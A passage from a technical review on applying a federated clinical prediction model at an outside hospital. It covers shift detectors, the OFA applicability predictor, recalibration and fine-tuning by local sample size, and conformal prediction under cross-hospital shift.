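D3M's results on small batches are less convincing. On the heart-disease data, it detected 38% of shifted batches of 10 patients, 25% of batches of 20 and 69% of batches of 50, with large differences between repeated runs. The published comparison also gives D3M an advantage. D3M was allowed a false alarm rate of up to 10%, while the figures for the older tests are those Ginsberg and colleagues reported at 5%. The stronger version of Detectron is also left out.

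D3M resembles average confidence more than its description suggests. It draws the random predictions from the model's own probabilities, after making them more or less extreme. If the adjusted probability of a patient's usual prediction is 90%, a random prediction will disagree with it 10% of the time. The average disagreement is therefore one minus the average adjusted confidence, so D3M will not raise an alarm if the model is confidently wrong at H.

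CALD, a 2026 detector by Nguyen and colleagues for prior-fitted networks, again uses retraining. It briefly retrains the last part of the network to predict correctly for a fixed set of training patients while contradicting its original predictions for H's patients. If the two groups are similar, these aims conflict and the error on the training patients stays high. CALD therefore flags a shift when this error is unusually low.

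With batches of 128, CALD detected the heart-disease shift 71% of the time at a 5% false alarm rate. On Camelyon17, it detected the shift 19% of the time with one prior-fitted network and 100% of the time with another. The researchers tuned the retraining for these results on data they knew to be shifted. H couldn't do that, but the researchers report similar average performance with a fixed setting. For now, a disagreement alarm is a reason for H to collect outcomes sooner, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the model is safe.

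### The Out-of-Federation Applicability predictor

Cacciatore and colleagues designed a tool for H's problem. Their federated model predicts diabetic retinopathy from 62 variables, such as age, other illnesses and laboratory tests. They trained it on 20,480 patients at the five chosen centres; the 15 outside centres had 17,648 patients. The average AUROC was 75.3% at the training centres and 58.2% at 13 of the outside centres (58.7% at all 15).

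The Out-of-Federation Applicability (OFA) predictor tries to estimate the AUROC at an outside centre by combining six quantities into one number:

$$X=\frac{\eta}{n}\times D_{\text{miss}}\times D_{\text{feat}}\times D_{\text{AE}}\times\bar p$$

- $\eta$ is the number of patients without retinopathy divided by the number with it, at the outside centre.
- $n$ is the centre's number of patients.
- $D_{\text{miss}}$ is the average distance between the centre's percentages of missing values and those of each training centre.
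- $D_{\text{feat}}$ is the same kind of distance for the 75th percentile of each variable.
- $D_{\text{AE}}$ is the average distance between the centre's typical patient and that of each training centre, after an autoencoder has compressed the records to six numbers.
- $\bar p$ is the average risk that the federated model predicts at the centre.

The training centres release the percentiles, missing-value rates and compressed averages that an outside centre needs for this calculation. A straight line then converts $X$ into a predicted AUROC:

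$$\widehat{\text{AUROC}}=aX+b$$

Cacciatore and colleagues fitted $a$ and $b$ to 13 outside centres whose AUROCs they knew, and kept two centres for testing. A larger $X$ means a lower predicted AUROC. The line explained 76.7% of the variation between the 13 centres, and its predictions were wrong by 6.1 points on average, compared with 12.2 points for always predicting the 13 centres' average AUROC. The 6.1-point error was measured on the centres used to fit the line, so it is likely to be too low for a new centre.

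The errors at the two test centres were 3.6 and 2.6 points. Both are small, but the second centre had only 25 patients. Because AUROC is a share of pairs, each matching a patient who had the outcome with one who did not, the reported 56.35% is possible only if the patients split 7 to 18 by outcome. The standard error is then about 13 points and the true AUROC could be from roughly 30% to 80%, so the prediction came within 2.6 points of the reported value mostly by luck.

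### What the regression learned

Two centres account for most of the regression line's apparent success. The model's AUROC was 22.22% at centre ID13 and 33.33% at ID19, far below chance, and the line predicted both well. Without them, the line would explain only about 20% of the variation between the other 11 centres, which is not statistically significant and is below the 60% minimum that Cacciatore and colleagues had set for accepting a regression.

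Both figures seem to come from very small samples. They equal two-ninths and one-third, and an AUROC tends to be such a simple fraction only when there are few pairs of patients to rank. For example, one patient with retinopathy and nine without would give nine pairs, and a model that ranked those ten patients at random would have a 30% chance of an AUROC of 22% or less. The paper's text gives no patient numbers for these two centres, but it mentions that some outside centres were extremely small.

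This matters because $X$ contains $1/n$. The number of records a centre holds can't change how well a finished model ranks its patients, only how precisely anyone can measure this. Small centres have a large $X$ and the most erratic AUROCs, so if the two smallest happen to have low AUROCs, the line will appear to predict failure. The ratio $\eta/n$ alone explained 52.9% of the variation. Adding $D_{\text{feat}}$ raised this to 70.6%, and the other three terms together added only six percentage points. Small centres may really differ in their patients or record-keeping, but 13 centres are too few to separate that from chance.

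Dividing by $n$ also gives large centres similar predictions, even when they differ in other ways. Centres ID5 to ID8 all have predicted AUROCs between 68.3% and 68.7%, while their actual values range from 51.1% to 76.1%.

Cacciatore and colleagues suggest the tool for centres without recorded outcomes, but a centre needs outcomes to calculate $\eta$, its ratio of healthy to affected patients. If H knows which patients have retinopathy, it can measure the AUROC directly. Otherwise, it could take the ratio from a national survey or, assuming prevalence shift, estimate it from the model's outputs. Nobody has tested whether the predictor works with such substitutes.

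### The suitability score

Cacciatore and colleagues convert the predicted AUROC into a suitability score, and consider the model safe to apply where the score is at least 50%:

$$\text{score}=r^2\times\frac{100-\lvert\widehat{\text{AUROC}}-75.27\rvert}{100}$$

Here $r^2$ is the share of variation that the line explains, 76.7%, and 75.27% is the average AUROC at the training centres. For the score to reach 50%, the fraction must be at least $50/76.7=0.652$, so the predicted AUROC can be up to 34.8 points below the training centres' average. A centre can therefore pass with a predicted AUROC of just over 40%, which is below chance.

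| Centre | Predicted AUROC | Observed AUROC | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID7 | 68.5% | 76.1% | 71.5% |
| ID6 | 68.3% | 51.1% | 71.4% |
| ID9 (test centre) | 64.8% | 68.4% | 68.7% |
| ID10 | 54.3% | 48.7% | 60.6% |
| ID16 (test centre) | 53.7% | 56.4% | 60.2% |
| ID19 | 30.6% | 33.3% | 42.5% |
| ID13 | 26.4% | 22.2% | 39.2% |

Thirteen of the 15 outside centres pass on this score, and only ID13 and ID19 fail. The model's AUROC was below 60% at five of the centres that passed, including ID10, where it ranked patients slightly worse than chance. ID6 and ID7 have almost the same score, although the model was nearly useless at ID6 and performed better at ID7 than its federation average.

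A better regression would make the score even more lenient. If the line explained all the variation, centres with a predicted AUROC of just over 25% would pass the 50% cut-off. If it explained 60%, the minimum predicted AUROC would be about 59%. This happens because the formula multiplies the quality of the regression by the predicted performance and compares the product with a fixed number.

H would do better to compare the lower end of a prediction interval with the lowest AUROC it is willing to accept. For the OFA predictor, a 95% interval would extend at least about 19 points either side of the estimate. The estimate of 68.3% for ID6 would then have a range of about 49% to 87%, which includes the true value, but its lower end is too low to justify switching the model on.

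A federation could keep the useful part of the idea by relating each hospital's leave-one-out AUROC to its distance from the other hospitals. It should leave out $n$ and $\eta$ and weight each hospital according to the precision of its AUROC. With eight hospitals, it could estimate the effect of perhaps one distance measure, and only roughly.

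## Recalibrating or fine-tuning on local patients

When patient outcomes start to arrive, Hospital H can measure how well the federated model works there and begin to correct it. Corrections range from moving a single cut-off to training a new model, and the larger ones need data from far more local patients.

| Change | Numbers fitted locally | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the decision threshold | 1 | Too many or too few alerts |
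| Change the intercept | 1 | Risks that are all too high or all too low |
| Change the intercept and slope | 2 | Risks that are also too extreme or too cautious |
| Retrain the last layer | One per feature, plus one | Features that matter more or less at H |
| Fine-tune the whole network | All the weights | Patterns that the federation's model never learned |
| Train a local model from scratch | All the weights | Anything, if H has enough patients |

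### Thresholds, intercepts and slopes

Recalibration turns the calibration equation into a correction. H fits $a$ and $b$ to its own outcomes and replaces each predicted risk $\hat p$ with $\hat p_{\text{new}}$:

$$\operatorname{logit}(\hat p_{\text{new}})=a+b\,\operatorname{logit}(\hat p)$$

To change only the intercept, H keeps $b$ at 1. If it fits both the intercept and the slope and gets $a=-0.8$ and $b=0.7$, a predicted risk of 1% becomes 1.8%, 5% becomes 5.4% and 40% becomes 25%. As long as $b$ is positive, recalibration keeps the patients in the same order of risk, so it can't improve AUROC. H needs only the predicted risks and the outcomes, so it can recalibrate a model whose weights it has never seen.

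Resetting the threshold can produce the same alerts as changing the intercept, but the doctor still sees the uncorrected risk, which matters if treatment depends on the number itself.

The number of fitted quantities largely determines how many cases H needs. For a logistic regression with $k$ fitted numbers and $E$ cases of a fairly rare outcome, the typical sampling error in a patient's log odds is about

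$$\sqrt{k/E}$$

With 100 cases, refitting the intercept alone gives a typical error of 0.10 in the log-odds, so the odds are typically wrong by about 10%. Refitting both intercept and slope raises the error to 0.14, or about 15% in the odds. Refitting a last layer with 50 features would give an error of 0.71, enough to double or halve a patient's odds.

### Delirium at a fifth hospital

The federated models of Wang and colleagues show why a hospital might need to recalibrate. Four Chinese hospitals supplied the training data, and the researchers kept each hospital's data separate to simulate a federation. A fifth hospital, a neuroscience centre in Beijing, supplied only test data, from 353 patients aged 65 or over who had surgery that did not involve the heart or nervous system.

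Delirium occurred within seven days of surgery in 13.8% of the training patients but only 5.7% of patients (20 people) at the fifth hospital. The model trained with federated averaging had an AUROC of 0.725 on other patients from the training hospitals and 0.701 at the fifth. It therefore ranked patients almost as well at the fifth hospital, but its predicted risks there were too high.

If the only difference is prevalence shift, H can correct the risks without fitting anything. The odds change by the factor

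$$\frac{0.057/0.943}{0.138/0.862}=0.378$$

A predicted risk of 20% has odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 0.378 gives 0.0945, which is a risk of 8.6%. Multiplying the odds by 0.378 is the same as adding $\ln 0.378=-0.97$ to the intercept. The hospital needs only its overall delirium rate, which it could take from an audit that doesn't link outcomes to individual predictions.

### When the prevalence correction is wrong

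The fifth hospital may differ in more than prevalence. Wang and colleagues point out that people who go to a neuroscience centre for other kinds of surgery may be an unusual group. If they are at lower risk, the model will already have predicted lower risks for them. If that explained the whole difference in prevalence, the model would correctly predict an average of 5.7%, and the correction would wrongly reduce a patient's 5.7% to 2.2%. The model did overestimate risk at the fifth hospital, so this can't be the whole explanation, but a factor of 0.378 could still be too strong. Fitting the intercept to individual outcomes avoids counting the same difference twice.

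The factor also depends on the prevalence reflected in the model's outputs, which may differ from the prevalence among the real training patients. Wang and colleagues added artificial delirium cases during training until there were 0.4 cases per non-case, a prevalence of about 29%. They then recalibrated the outputs on the original training patients. If H received the network without this recalibration, the factor would be about $0.0604/0.4=0.15$, and a raw output of 20% would correspond to a risk of 3.6%. The federation should therefore release the recalibration step with the weights.

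A low recorded rate can also mean that staff look for delirium less often. The correction would then make the predictions agree with incomplete records.

By contrast, the kidney-injury model from the same study made predictions that were too extreme at the fifth hospital, with calibration slopes below 1, and its AUROC fell from 0.780 to 0.741. Kidney injury was about as common there (6.2%) as in training (5.3%), and the calibration intercepts were close to 0. A prevalence correction would have raised every patient's predicted odds by 18% without changing the slope.

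Wang and colleagues kept the calibration fixed at the fifth hospital but suggest recalibrating locally before clinical use. With only 20 cases of delirium there, recalibration would have been imprecise.

### Uncertainty with 20, 100 and 200 cases

The table shows approximate 95% intervals for the delirium model at an incidence of 5.7%. The AUROC interval for 20 cases comes from the study. The other figures were calculated assuming that the AUROC is 0.70 and that the predicted risks are correct after adjustment.

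| | 20 cases | 100 cases | 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients H must follow | 353 | 1,765 | 3,530 |
| Real risk behind a corrected 8.6% | 5.6% to 13.0% | 7.1% to 10.4% | 7.6% to 9.8% |
| Calibration slope of 1 | 0.37 to 1.63 | 0.72 to 1.28 | 0.80 to 1.20 |
| AUROC of 0.70 | 0.58 to 0.81 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.66 to 0.74 |
| Sensitivity of 85% | 64% to 95% | 77% to 91% | 79% to 89% |

With 20 cases, the hospital can tell that predicted risks are much too high, but not whether they are too extreme. A threshold that seems to catch 85% of cases might catch only two-thirds.

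A common rule of thumb for validating a model is to use at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. *External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021) tested this rule with simulated data and found that even 200 of each was often too few to measure calibration precisely. When half of the patients had the outcome and the predicted risks varied widely, the 95% interval for AUROC was on average 0.14 wide with 100 cases and 0.09 wide with 200. The spread of predicted risks also affects precision, because it is hard to estimate a calibration slope from patients with similar risks.

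Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, illustrate the danger with a model that predicts deterioration in patients admitted with COVID-19. They assumed that the model was perfectly calibrated and drew 100 random samples of 100 patients each, with about 43 cases per sample. For predicted risks below 5%, the observed risks on the calibration curves still ranged from about 0 to 30%. A hospital that recalibrated to one of these curves would have made a perfectly calibrated model less accurate.

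Riley and colleagues recommend choosing an acceptable interval width for each measure and calculating the sample size from it. For the COVID-19 model, *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* reports that an AUROC interval 0.1 wide requires 149 cases, and an interval 0.22 wide for the ratio of observed to expected cases requires 182. A slope interval 0.3 wide requires 408 cases, which means a total sample of 949 patients.

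This guidance is for checking a model. Riley and colleagues don't cover the sample size for updating one, which can be smaller because an imprecise correction can still be better than none. Changing the intercept reduces the average squared error on the log-odds scale if the old intercept is off by more than the sampling error of the new one, which is about $1/\sqrt{E}$ for $E$ cases. If the delirium model's intercept is off by 0.97, the change is likely to help after only a few cases. If the odds are only 10% too high, H would need about 110 cases. Similarly, correcting a slope of 0.8 in the delirium example is likely to help after about 50 cases.

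If H has few cases, it can also apply only part of the estimated change to guard against chance results. It should then check the corrected model on later patients, because testing it on the patients used to fit the correction will make it look better than it is.

### Retraining the last layer

If the model ranks patients badly, recalibration won't help and H has to change the weights. The smallest change of this kind keeps the network's representation $z$ and refits only the last layer. H can limit the sampling error by penalising any departure from the federation's weights $w_F$:

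$$\min_w\;\sum_{i}\ell(w^{\top}z_i,y_i)+\lambda\lVert w-w_F\rVert^2$$

A very large $\lambda$ leaves the federated model unchanged, and a small one lets the local patients' data determine the last layer. H can choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the layer to some of its patients and testing it on the rest.

Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, trained a network with 77 million weights on 122,251 intensive-care stays from three American health systems. The network learned to predict the next event in a patient's record, such as a blood test or a transfer. Networks like this, which learn general patterns before anyone chooses an outcome to predict, are called foundation models. The researchers then froze the network and fitted a last layer for each of 12 outcomes, including death and the need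 for a ventilator. Each last layer was a penalised logistic regression on the network's representations.

Networks trained and tested in the same health system had an average AUROC of 0.810, which fell to 0.785 when the network came from another system. The average for LightGBM, a standard method based on decision trees, fell from 0.793 to 0.715. This comparison probably favors the network. Burkhart and colleagues describe fitting the logistic regressions on each system's own training patients, so the transferred network could use local outcomes, while the transferred LightGBM models apparently could not. The result is better evidence for retraining the last layer than for using a foundation model unchanged. The samples were also large, with about 15,400 training patients in the smallest system.

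### Fine-tuning the whole network

*Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings* (Yang, Soltan and Clifton, 2022) compared several of these options at the same hospitals, but without federated learning. Four English hospital groups (NHS trusts) each had a neural network that screened emergency patients for COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs. The researchers tested each network at the other trusts without changes, with a new threshold, and after fine-tuning all its weights. They set the thresholds to catch 85% of cases.

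| Trust | COVID-19 cases for local training | AUROC, unchanged | AUROC, fine-tuned | AUROC, trained locally | Sensitivity, unchanged | Sensitivity, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 556 | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.878 | 76% | 80% |
| Portsmouth | 1,182 | 0.869 | 0.889 | 0.902 | 67% | 79% |
| Birmingham | 255 | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 71% | 88% |
| Bedfordshire | 85 | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.902 | 86% | 86% |

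The most obvious failure of the unchanged models was missed cases, and a new threshold recovered at least half of the shortfall at the three trusts with a shortfall. Fine-tuning raised AUROC by only 0.007 to 0.020. Local training did slightly better than fine-tuning at three trusts, but it used twice as many training patients. Bedfordshire's test set had only 29 cases, too few to tell which method is best there.

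Yang and colleagues made only small changes to the weights at each step to reduce catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned from earlier patients as it adapts to new ones. Forgetting matters at H if its first few hundred patients include hardly anyone with a rare condition of which the federation had many cases. The fine-tuned model may get worse for such patients, and H's own test set will have too few of them to show it.

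Fine-tuning the weights that produce the representation also invalidates the federation's reference summary and alarm thresholds for the shift checks, and H can't recalculate them without the training patients' data. Recalibration and last-layer retraining avoid this problem because they leave the representation unchanged. Fine-tuning can also change the model's legal status, and H would have to repeat the fine-tuning whenever the federation released a new version.

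### Adapting without outcomes

H may want to adapt the model before H has any outcomes. One option is to estimate the local prevalence from the model's outputs and adjust the intercept to match, but this assumes prevalence shift, and that assumption may be wrong. Other methods try to make H's data look more like the training data.

The simplest of these standardises each variable with H's own mean and standard deviation. Yang and colleagues did this at every trust, so even their "unchanged" models had already been adapted to the local inputs. Local standardisation helps if a laboratory's analyser reads consistently high, but does harm if the values are high because more patients are ill.

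Suppose a blood marker averages 0 in patients without pneumonia and 2 in patients with it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Pneumonia affects 10% of patients in the federation and 20% at H. A patient with a value of 2 has a 45% risk of pneumonia in the federation and a 65% risk at H. H's overall average is higher because it has more pneumonia, so local standardisation gives the same patient a lower standardised value. A model that uses only this marker would then predict 29%. If H had used the federation's mean and standard deviation, the model would have predicted 45%, which is closer to the true risk of 65%.

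Batch normalisation raises the same problem inside a neural network. Many image models standardise each internal feature $h$ and then rescale it:

$$h'=\gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned weights, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. H can replace the federation's $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ with values from its own images. This may remove the effect of a new scanner, but it also removes part of any real difference in disease. If H recalculates the values for each small batch, a patient's prediction will even depend on who else was scanned that morning.

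Test-time adaptation goes further and changes some weights while the model is in use. A common version minimises the entropy of the predictions, which is highest at a risk of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%:

$$-\hat p\log\hat p-(1-\hat p)\log(1-\hat p)$$

If the method could adjust each patient's log odds $u=\operatorname{logit}(\hat p)$ separately, a step of size $\eta$ would be

$$u\leftarrow u+\eta\,\hat p(1-\hat p)\,u$$

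so every prediction would move further from 50%. For images of clearly different objects, this can sharpen predictions that were already mostly right. Clinical risks are often uncertain for good reason. If 100 patients each have a correct predicted risk of 20%, about 20 of them will have the outcome, but the method would push all 100 risks towards zero. It would record this as an improvement, and H would have no outcomes to contradict it.

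Harmonisation changes the images instead of the model, for example by matching their colours and contrast to those of a reference hospital's images. In *When to Adapt?*, Shiranthika and Saeedi (2026) compared harmonisation with adapting the model on six imaging tasks, each with four datasets. They recommend harmonisation when images differ mainly in appearance, and adapting the model when the anatomy or the shape of the disease differs.

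Their results also show that harmonisation can fail badly. On one set of breast ultrasound scans, ordinary federated averaging outlined tumours with a Dice score of 0.91, where 1 means perfect overlap with the true outline. The score was 0.04 after CUT, an image-translation method, altered the images. For tuberculosis on chest X-rays, harmonisation greatly improved the federated model at the two smallest centres, but at the larger of the two, a model trained only on local images did better than every harmonisation method.

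The methods are hard to rank from this study. Some test sets had fewer than 20 images, and one adaptation method scored a perfect 1.0000 on three of the four polyp datasets, which is implausible for a task that involves tracing outlines. All the centres also took part in training, with known outcomes, so none was in H's position.

### Using the model unchanged or training locally

Kazlouski, Montoya Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards practical federated learning and evaluation for medical prediction models*, compared three options for each of 11 hospitals: training its own model, joining a federation, or using the federated model without contributing data, which the researchers call free-riding. They used public data from prostate-cancer studies to predict which men had cancer serious enough to justify a biopsy.

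The average AUROC was 84.0% for local training, 84.2% for joining and 83.9% for free-riding, but the results varied with hospital size. Local training was better at the largest hospitals, which had up to 1,640 patients, and free-riding was better at the smallest, which had as few as 133. When the researchers varied the number of local training patients, local training became the best of the three at about 250. Joining became noticeably better than free-riding at about the same number, so a hospital with enough patients to gain from joining could do better by training alone.

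The threshold of 250 is probably low for clinical models in general, because the prostate model has only eight coefficients and an intercept, and one of its inputs is a radiologist's score that already predicts cancer fairly well. Kazlouski and colleagues measured only AUROC, so they could not show whether the free-riding hospitals received correct risks, and they didn't try fine-tuning the federated model. When tested on other hospitals' patients, local models scored 4.1 points lower on average than models trained by several hospitals, which suggests that local models may cope less well if a hospital's own patients change.

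A second study with 19 hospitals, *Hospital Participation in Federated Learning* (Kazlouski, Montoya Perez and colleagues, 2025), again found that local models often performed about as well as federated ones. It suggests that a few hospitals with good data could build a model for many others to use.

Local training needs more patients to catch up when the model is much larger. Burkhart and colleagues trained a federated network at two health systems and tested it at the third, which stood in for an outside hospital. Networks trained only at the third system became competitive after about 3,000 stays, although the number varied with the system and the measure. The comparison overstates the transferred network's advantage at small sample sizes if its last layer was still fitted on every local training patient, because a hospital with 500 patients could fit that layer on only those 500.

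With their full training sets, the three systems gained almost nothing from federation. Compared with local networks given the same amount of training, the best federated method changed AUROC by +0.001, −0.002 and −0.008. Pooling all the records helped only slightly, so averaging weights was not the main reason federation helped so little.

The delirium study falls between these two. At one hospital with 562 patients, a local model had an AUROC of 0.665 and the federated model 0.825, a significant difference even though only 18 test patients had delirium. At the other three hospitals, including one with 487 patients, the differences were small and could easily be due to chance. All four hospitals had helped train the federated model, so an outside hospital should expect a smaller advantage.

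### Matching the change to the number of local cases

These studies and the calculations above suggest the following starting points. The boundaries are rough, and the last two rows are based more on judgement than on direct comparisons.

| Local cases with known outcomes | Change most likely to help |
|---|---|
| None | No change, or a prevalence correction if H trusts its outcome rate |
| About 20 | Intercept, if the risks are clearly wrong |
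| 50 to 200 | Intercept, and slope if it is far from 1 |
| Several hundred | Penalised last layer or cautious fine-tuning |
| A thousand or more | Fine-tuning, compared with a local model |

The table counts cases because a hospital with many patients can still have very few cases of a given outcome to learn from. At the rates in Burkhart and colleagues' data, 3,000 intensive-care stays would include about 840 patients who needed a ventilator after the first day but only about six who developed severely low sodium. H could reasonably train its own model for ventilator use and still depend on the federation for low sodium.

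None of these studies directly compares recalibrating a federated model, fine-tuning it, and training a local model as an outside hospital's records accumulate. The nearest evidence is an earlier study, described by Burkhart and colleagues, that moved models of patient records from Stanford to hospitals in Boston and Toronto. With further training on local data, the models quickly matched the best local performance. H can make the comparison itself by setting aside its most recent patients and testing every candidate on them, including the unchanged model. If a more complex candidate beats a simpler one by less than the test's uncertainty, H should keep the simpler one.

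## Withholding predictions from a patient or a whole hospital

Hospital H may have to wait months for enough outcomes to correct the model. Until then, it can limit the harm from wrong predictions by withholding predictions, either for patients who seem unlike those in the training data or for everyone.

### Coverage and selective risk

Let $g(x)=1$ if H shows the prediction for a patient with inputs $x$, and $g(x)=0$ if H withholds it. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) defines two measures for such a rule:

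$$\text{coverage}=\mathbb E[g(x)],\qquad \text{selective risk}=\frac{\mathbb E[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\mathbb E[g(x)]}$$

Coverage is the share of patients who get a prediction, and selective risk is the average error for those patients. H can usually reduce selective risk by giving predictions to fewer patients.

Suppose 100 of H's next 1,000 patients are unlike the training data, and H's detector passes 95% of familiar patients and 56% of unfamiliar ones. The 56% figure was DIsoN's average for images with artefacts.

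| | Patients | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 900 | 855 | 45 |
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 56 | 44 |
| Total | 1,000 | 911 | 89 |

The model still gives a prediction for 91% of patients, including more than half of the unfamiliar ones. If it is wrong for 10% of familiar patients and 40% of unfamiliar patients, withholding lowers the error rate among the predictions given from 13.0% to 11.8%. A perfect detector, which would withhold predictions for all unfamiliar patients and no familiar ones, would lower it to 10%.

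The model would have been right about 67 of the 89 patients and wrong about 22, or 25%. If doctors would otherwise have followed the model, withholding its predictions reduces errors only if the doctors' own judgement is wrong for fewer than 25% of these patients. That isn't certain, because patients who are unusual for the model may be unusual for the doctors too.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single prediction with a set of possible outcomes, and H can withhold the prediction when the set doesn't contain exactly one. The method needs $n$ calibration patients, who have known outcomes and took no part in training. Each gets a score for how badly the predicted risk $\hat p$ fits the true outcome. You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, use

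$$s(x,y)=\begin{cases}1-\hat p & \text{if } y=1\\ \hat p & \text{if } y=0\end{cases}$$

If H accepts an error rate of $\alpha$, the threshold $q$ is the $r$-th smallest score, where $r=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. With $n=99$ calibration patients and $\alpha=10\%$, $q$ is the 90th smallest score. A new patient's set contains every outcome whose score is at most $q$.

Suppose $q$ is 0.7. For a patient with a predicted risk of 20%, pneumonia scores 0.8 and no pneumonia scores 0.2, so the set contains only "no pneumonia". At a predicted risk of 50%, both outcomes score 0.5, so the set contains both and H withholds the prediction. If $q$ were below 0.5, the patient with 50% risk would get an empty set, because both scores would exceed $q$.

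The set contains the true outcome with probability at least $1-\alpha$, provided that the new patient and the calibration patients are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. The new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ scores. With 99 calibration patients, it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90 of the 100 scores. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but a bad model produces more sets that don't identify a single outcome.

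Researchers also use "coverage" to mean the share of prediction sets that contain the true outcome. Calling this "conformal coverage" helps avoid confusing it with how many patients get a usable prediction.

### Exchangeability at an outside hospital

The conformal coverage guarantee assumes that patients at hospital H are exchangeable with those used to set the threshold $q$. If the federation sets $q$ on its own patients, this assumption fails unless the two distributions match. A difference in prevalence alone can break the guarantee. Suppose the prediction sets contain the true outcome for 95% of patients without pneumonia but only 45% of those with it. Coverage is then 90% where 10% of patients have pneumonia, but 85% at H, where 20% do.

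*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows this failure by changing how common each class is in a test set. It recommends reweighting the calibration patients to match the local outcome rate, if the hospital knows that rate. The federation could also set a separate threshold for each outcome, which would keep the guarantee under pure prevalence shift, but neither change protects against concept shift.

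The drop in conformal coverage varies greatly. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), the target coverage for models of chronic kidney disease was 90%, but coverage was 22% to 25% on intensive-care data from another population. Two of the models still gave at least 99% of these patients a single definite answer, and about three-quarters of those answers were wrong. A hospital using either model would have withheld almost no predictions if it withheld only those without a single definite answer. The paper describes the fall in coverage as an immediate warning to whoever runs the system, but nobody can calculate coverage without knowing patients' outcomes.

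You et al. found much smaller errors when they predicted deaths at 82 American hospitals. They set thresholds at some of the hospitals and tested them at others. They chose a measurement that some hospitals recorded far more often than others, then compared patients with and without that measurement. With one threshold for everyone, the worse of the two groups was 2.9 to 4.0 percentage points away from the 90% target on average, depending on the model. Separate thresholds reduced this to between 1.7 and 2.6 points.

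Those figures pool patients from all the test hospitals. When You and colleagues evaluated each hospital separately, the improvement shrank for all three models, and for one of them separate thresholds did worse than a single one. For the other two, the improvement shrank mostly because errors in opposite directions at different hospitals had cancelled out in the pooled figures. H should ask the federation for results from each hospital, because H could have large errors even if the average is good.

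### Conformal risk control

When a model outlines a tumour on a scan, H may care more about how much of the tumour the predicted region misses than about whether the region is exactly right. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends conformal prediction to losses such as the share of the tumour missed. The region includes every point whose predicted probability of being tumour is at least $1-\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ enlarges the region, so the share missed cannot increase.

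Let $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ be the average share missed in $n$ calibration scans, and $B$ the largest possible loss, which is 1. The method chooses the smallest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R_n(\lambda)+\frac{B}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

The term $B/(n+1)$ comes from assuming that the region misses the next patient's whole tumour. If no $\lambda$ meets the condition, the method uses the largest value, and the region becomes the entire scan.

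Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, with 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for testing. Over 1,000 random splits, the regions missed 9.87% of the polyp on average, against a target of 10%. The standard deviation between splits was 1.14 percentage points, so many splits exceeded the target. The guarantee allows this because it concerns the average over both the calibration sample and the new patient, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states. The random splits also made the calibration and test images exchangeable, which H cannot arrange.

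### Brain scans from 20 institutions

Shahid (2026), in *When Average Calibration Fails*, applied risk control to FeTS-2022, a federated collection of 1,251 brain scans. The target was to miss no more than 10% of the tumour. He analysed the 20 institutions with at least six patients, used half of each institution's scans for calibration and half for testing, and repeated this for three random splits.

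| Threshold | Institutions above the target | Share missed at the worst institution | Size of region relative to tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold from pooled scans | 8.0 | 17.8% | 1.5 times |
| Each institution's own threshold | 1.3 | 11.1% | 83 times |
| Plain average of the institutions' thresholds | 1.7 | 11.3% | 2.3 times |
| Mixture of local and pooled results | 2.7 | 12.5% | 2.0 times |

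The pooled threshold works on average because large institutions dominate it. The count of eight is a noisy measure of failure, since an institution with only three test scans can exceed 10% by chance. Institution 18 is stronger evidence because it had 382 patients, and the pooled threshold missed 15.0% of the tumour there.

Local thresholds fail instead because many institutions have too few calibration scans. With five scans, $B/(n+1)$ is $1/6$, or 16.7%, which exceeds the 10% target even if the model misses nothing. An institution needs at least nine scans to meet the target, and with exactly nine the model must not miss any tumour in them. *Federated brain tumor segmentation* (2024) reports that about 61% of the 23 institutions in the full collection have fewer than 15 scans. Roughly 11 of Shahid's 20 institutions therefore had seven calibration scans or fewer, and their "regions" were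 whole scans, which explains most of the 83-fold average.

It also makes the good result for the plain average less convincing. Those small institutions contribute the maximum threshold whatever their scans look like, which raises the average. The rule is cautious because the federation has many tiny members, so a federation of five large hospitals would not get the same benefit.

The mixture in the last row combines an institution's own results with the pooled ones, giving its own results the weight

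$$w_k=\frac{n_k}{n_k+19}$$

An institution with 19 calibration scans gives equal weight to its own results and the pooled results. Shahid chose 19 after comparing results on the test scans, so the figure of 2.7 failures may be too low.

An outside hospital without labelled scans has $n_k=0$ and a weight of zero, so it gets the pooled threshold. The federation could send it the more cautious plain average instead, but Shahid did not test either threshold at an institution that had supplied no calibration scans. *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee* offers guarantees for a chosen mixture of groups that the federation specifies in advance. H could request its own mix of age groups, but the guarantee would still assume that patients within each group have the same distribution at H as in the federation.

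Shahid used a published, centrally trained network rather than a federated model. He says its training data came from BraTS 2021, a public collection of brain scans. According to *The MICCAI Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) Challenge 2024* (2025), the FeTS data come from the same collection. If his description is right, the network had been trained on scans that he used for testing.

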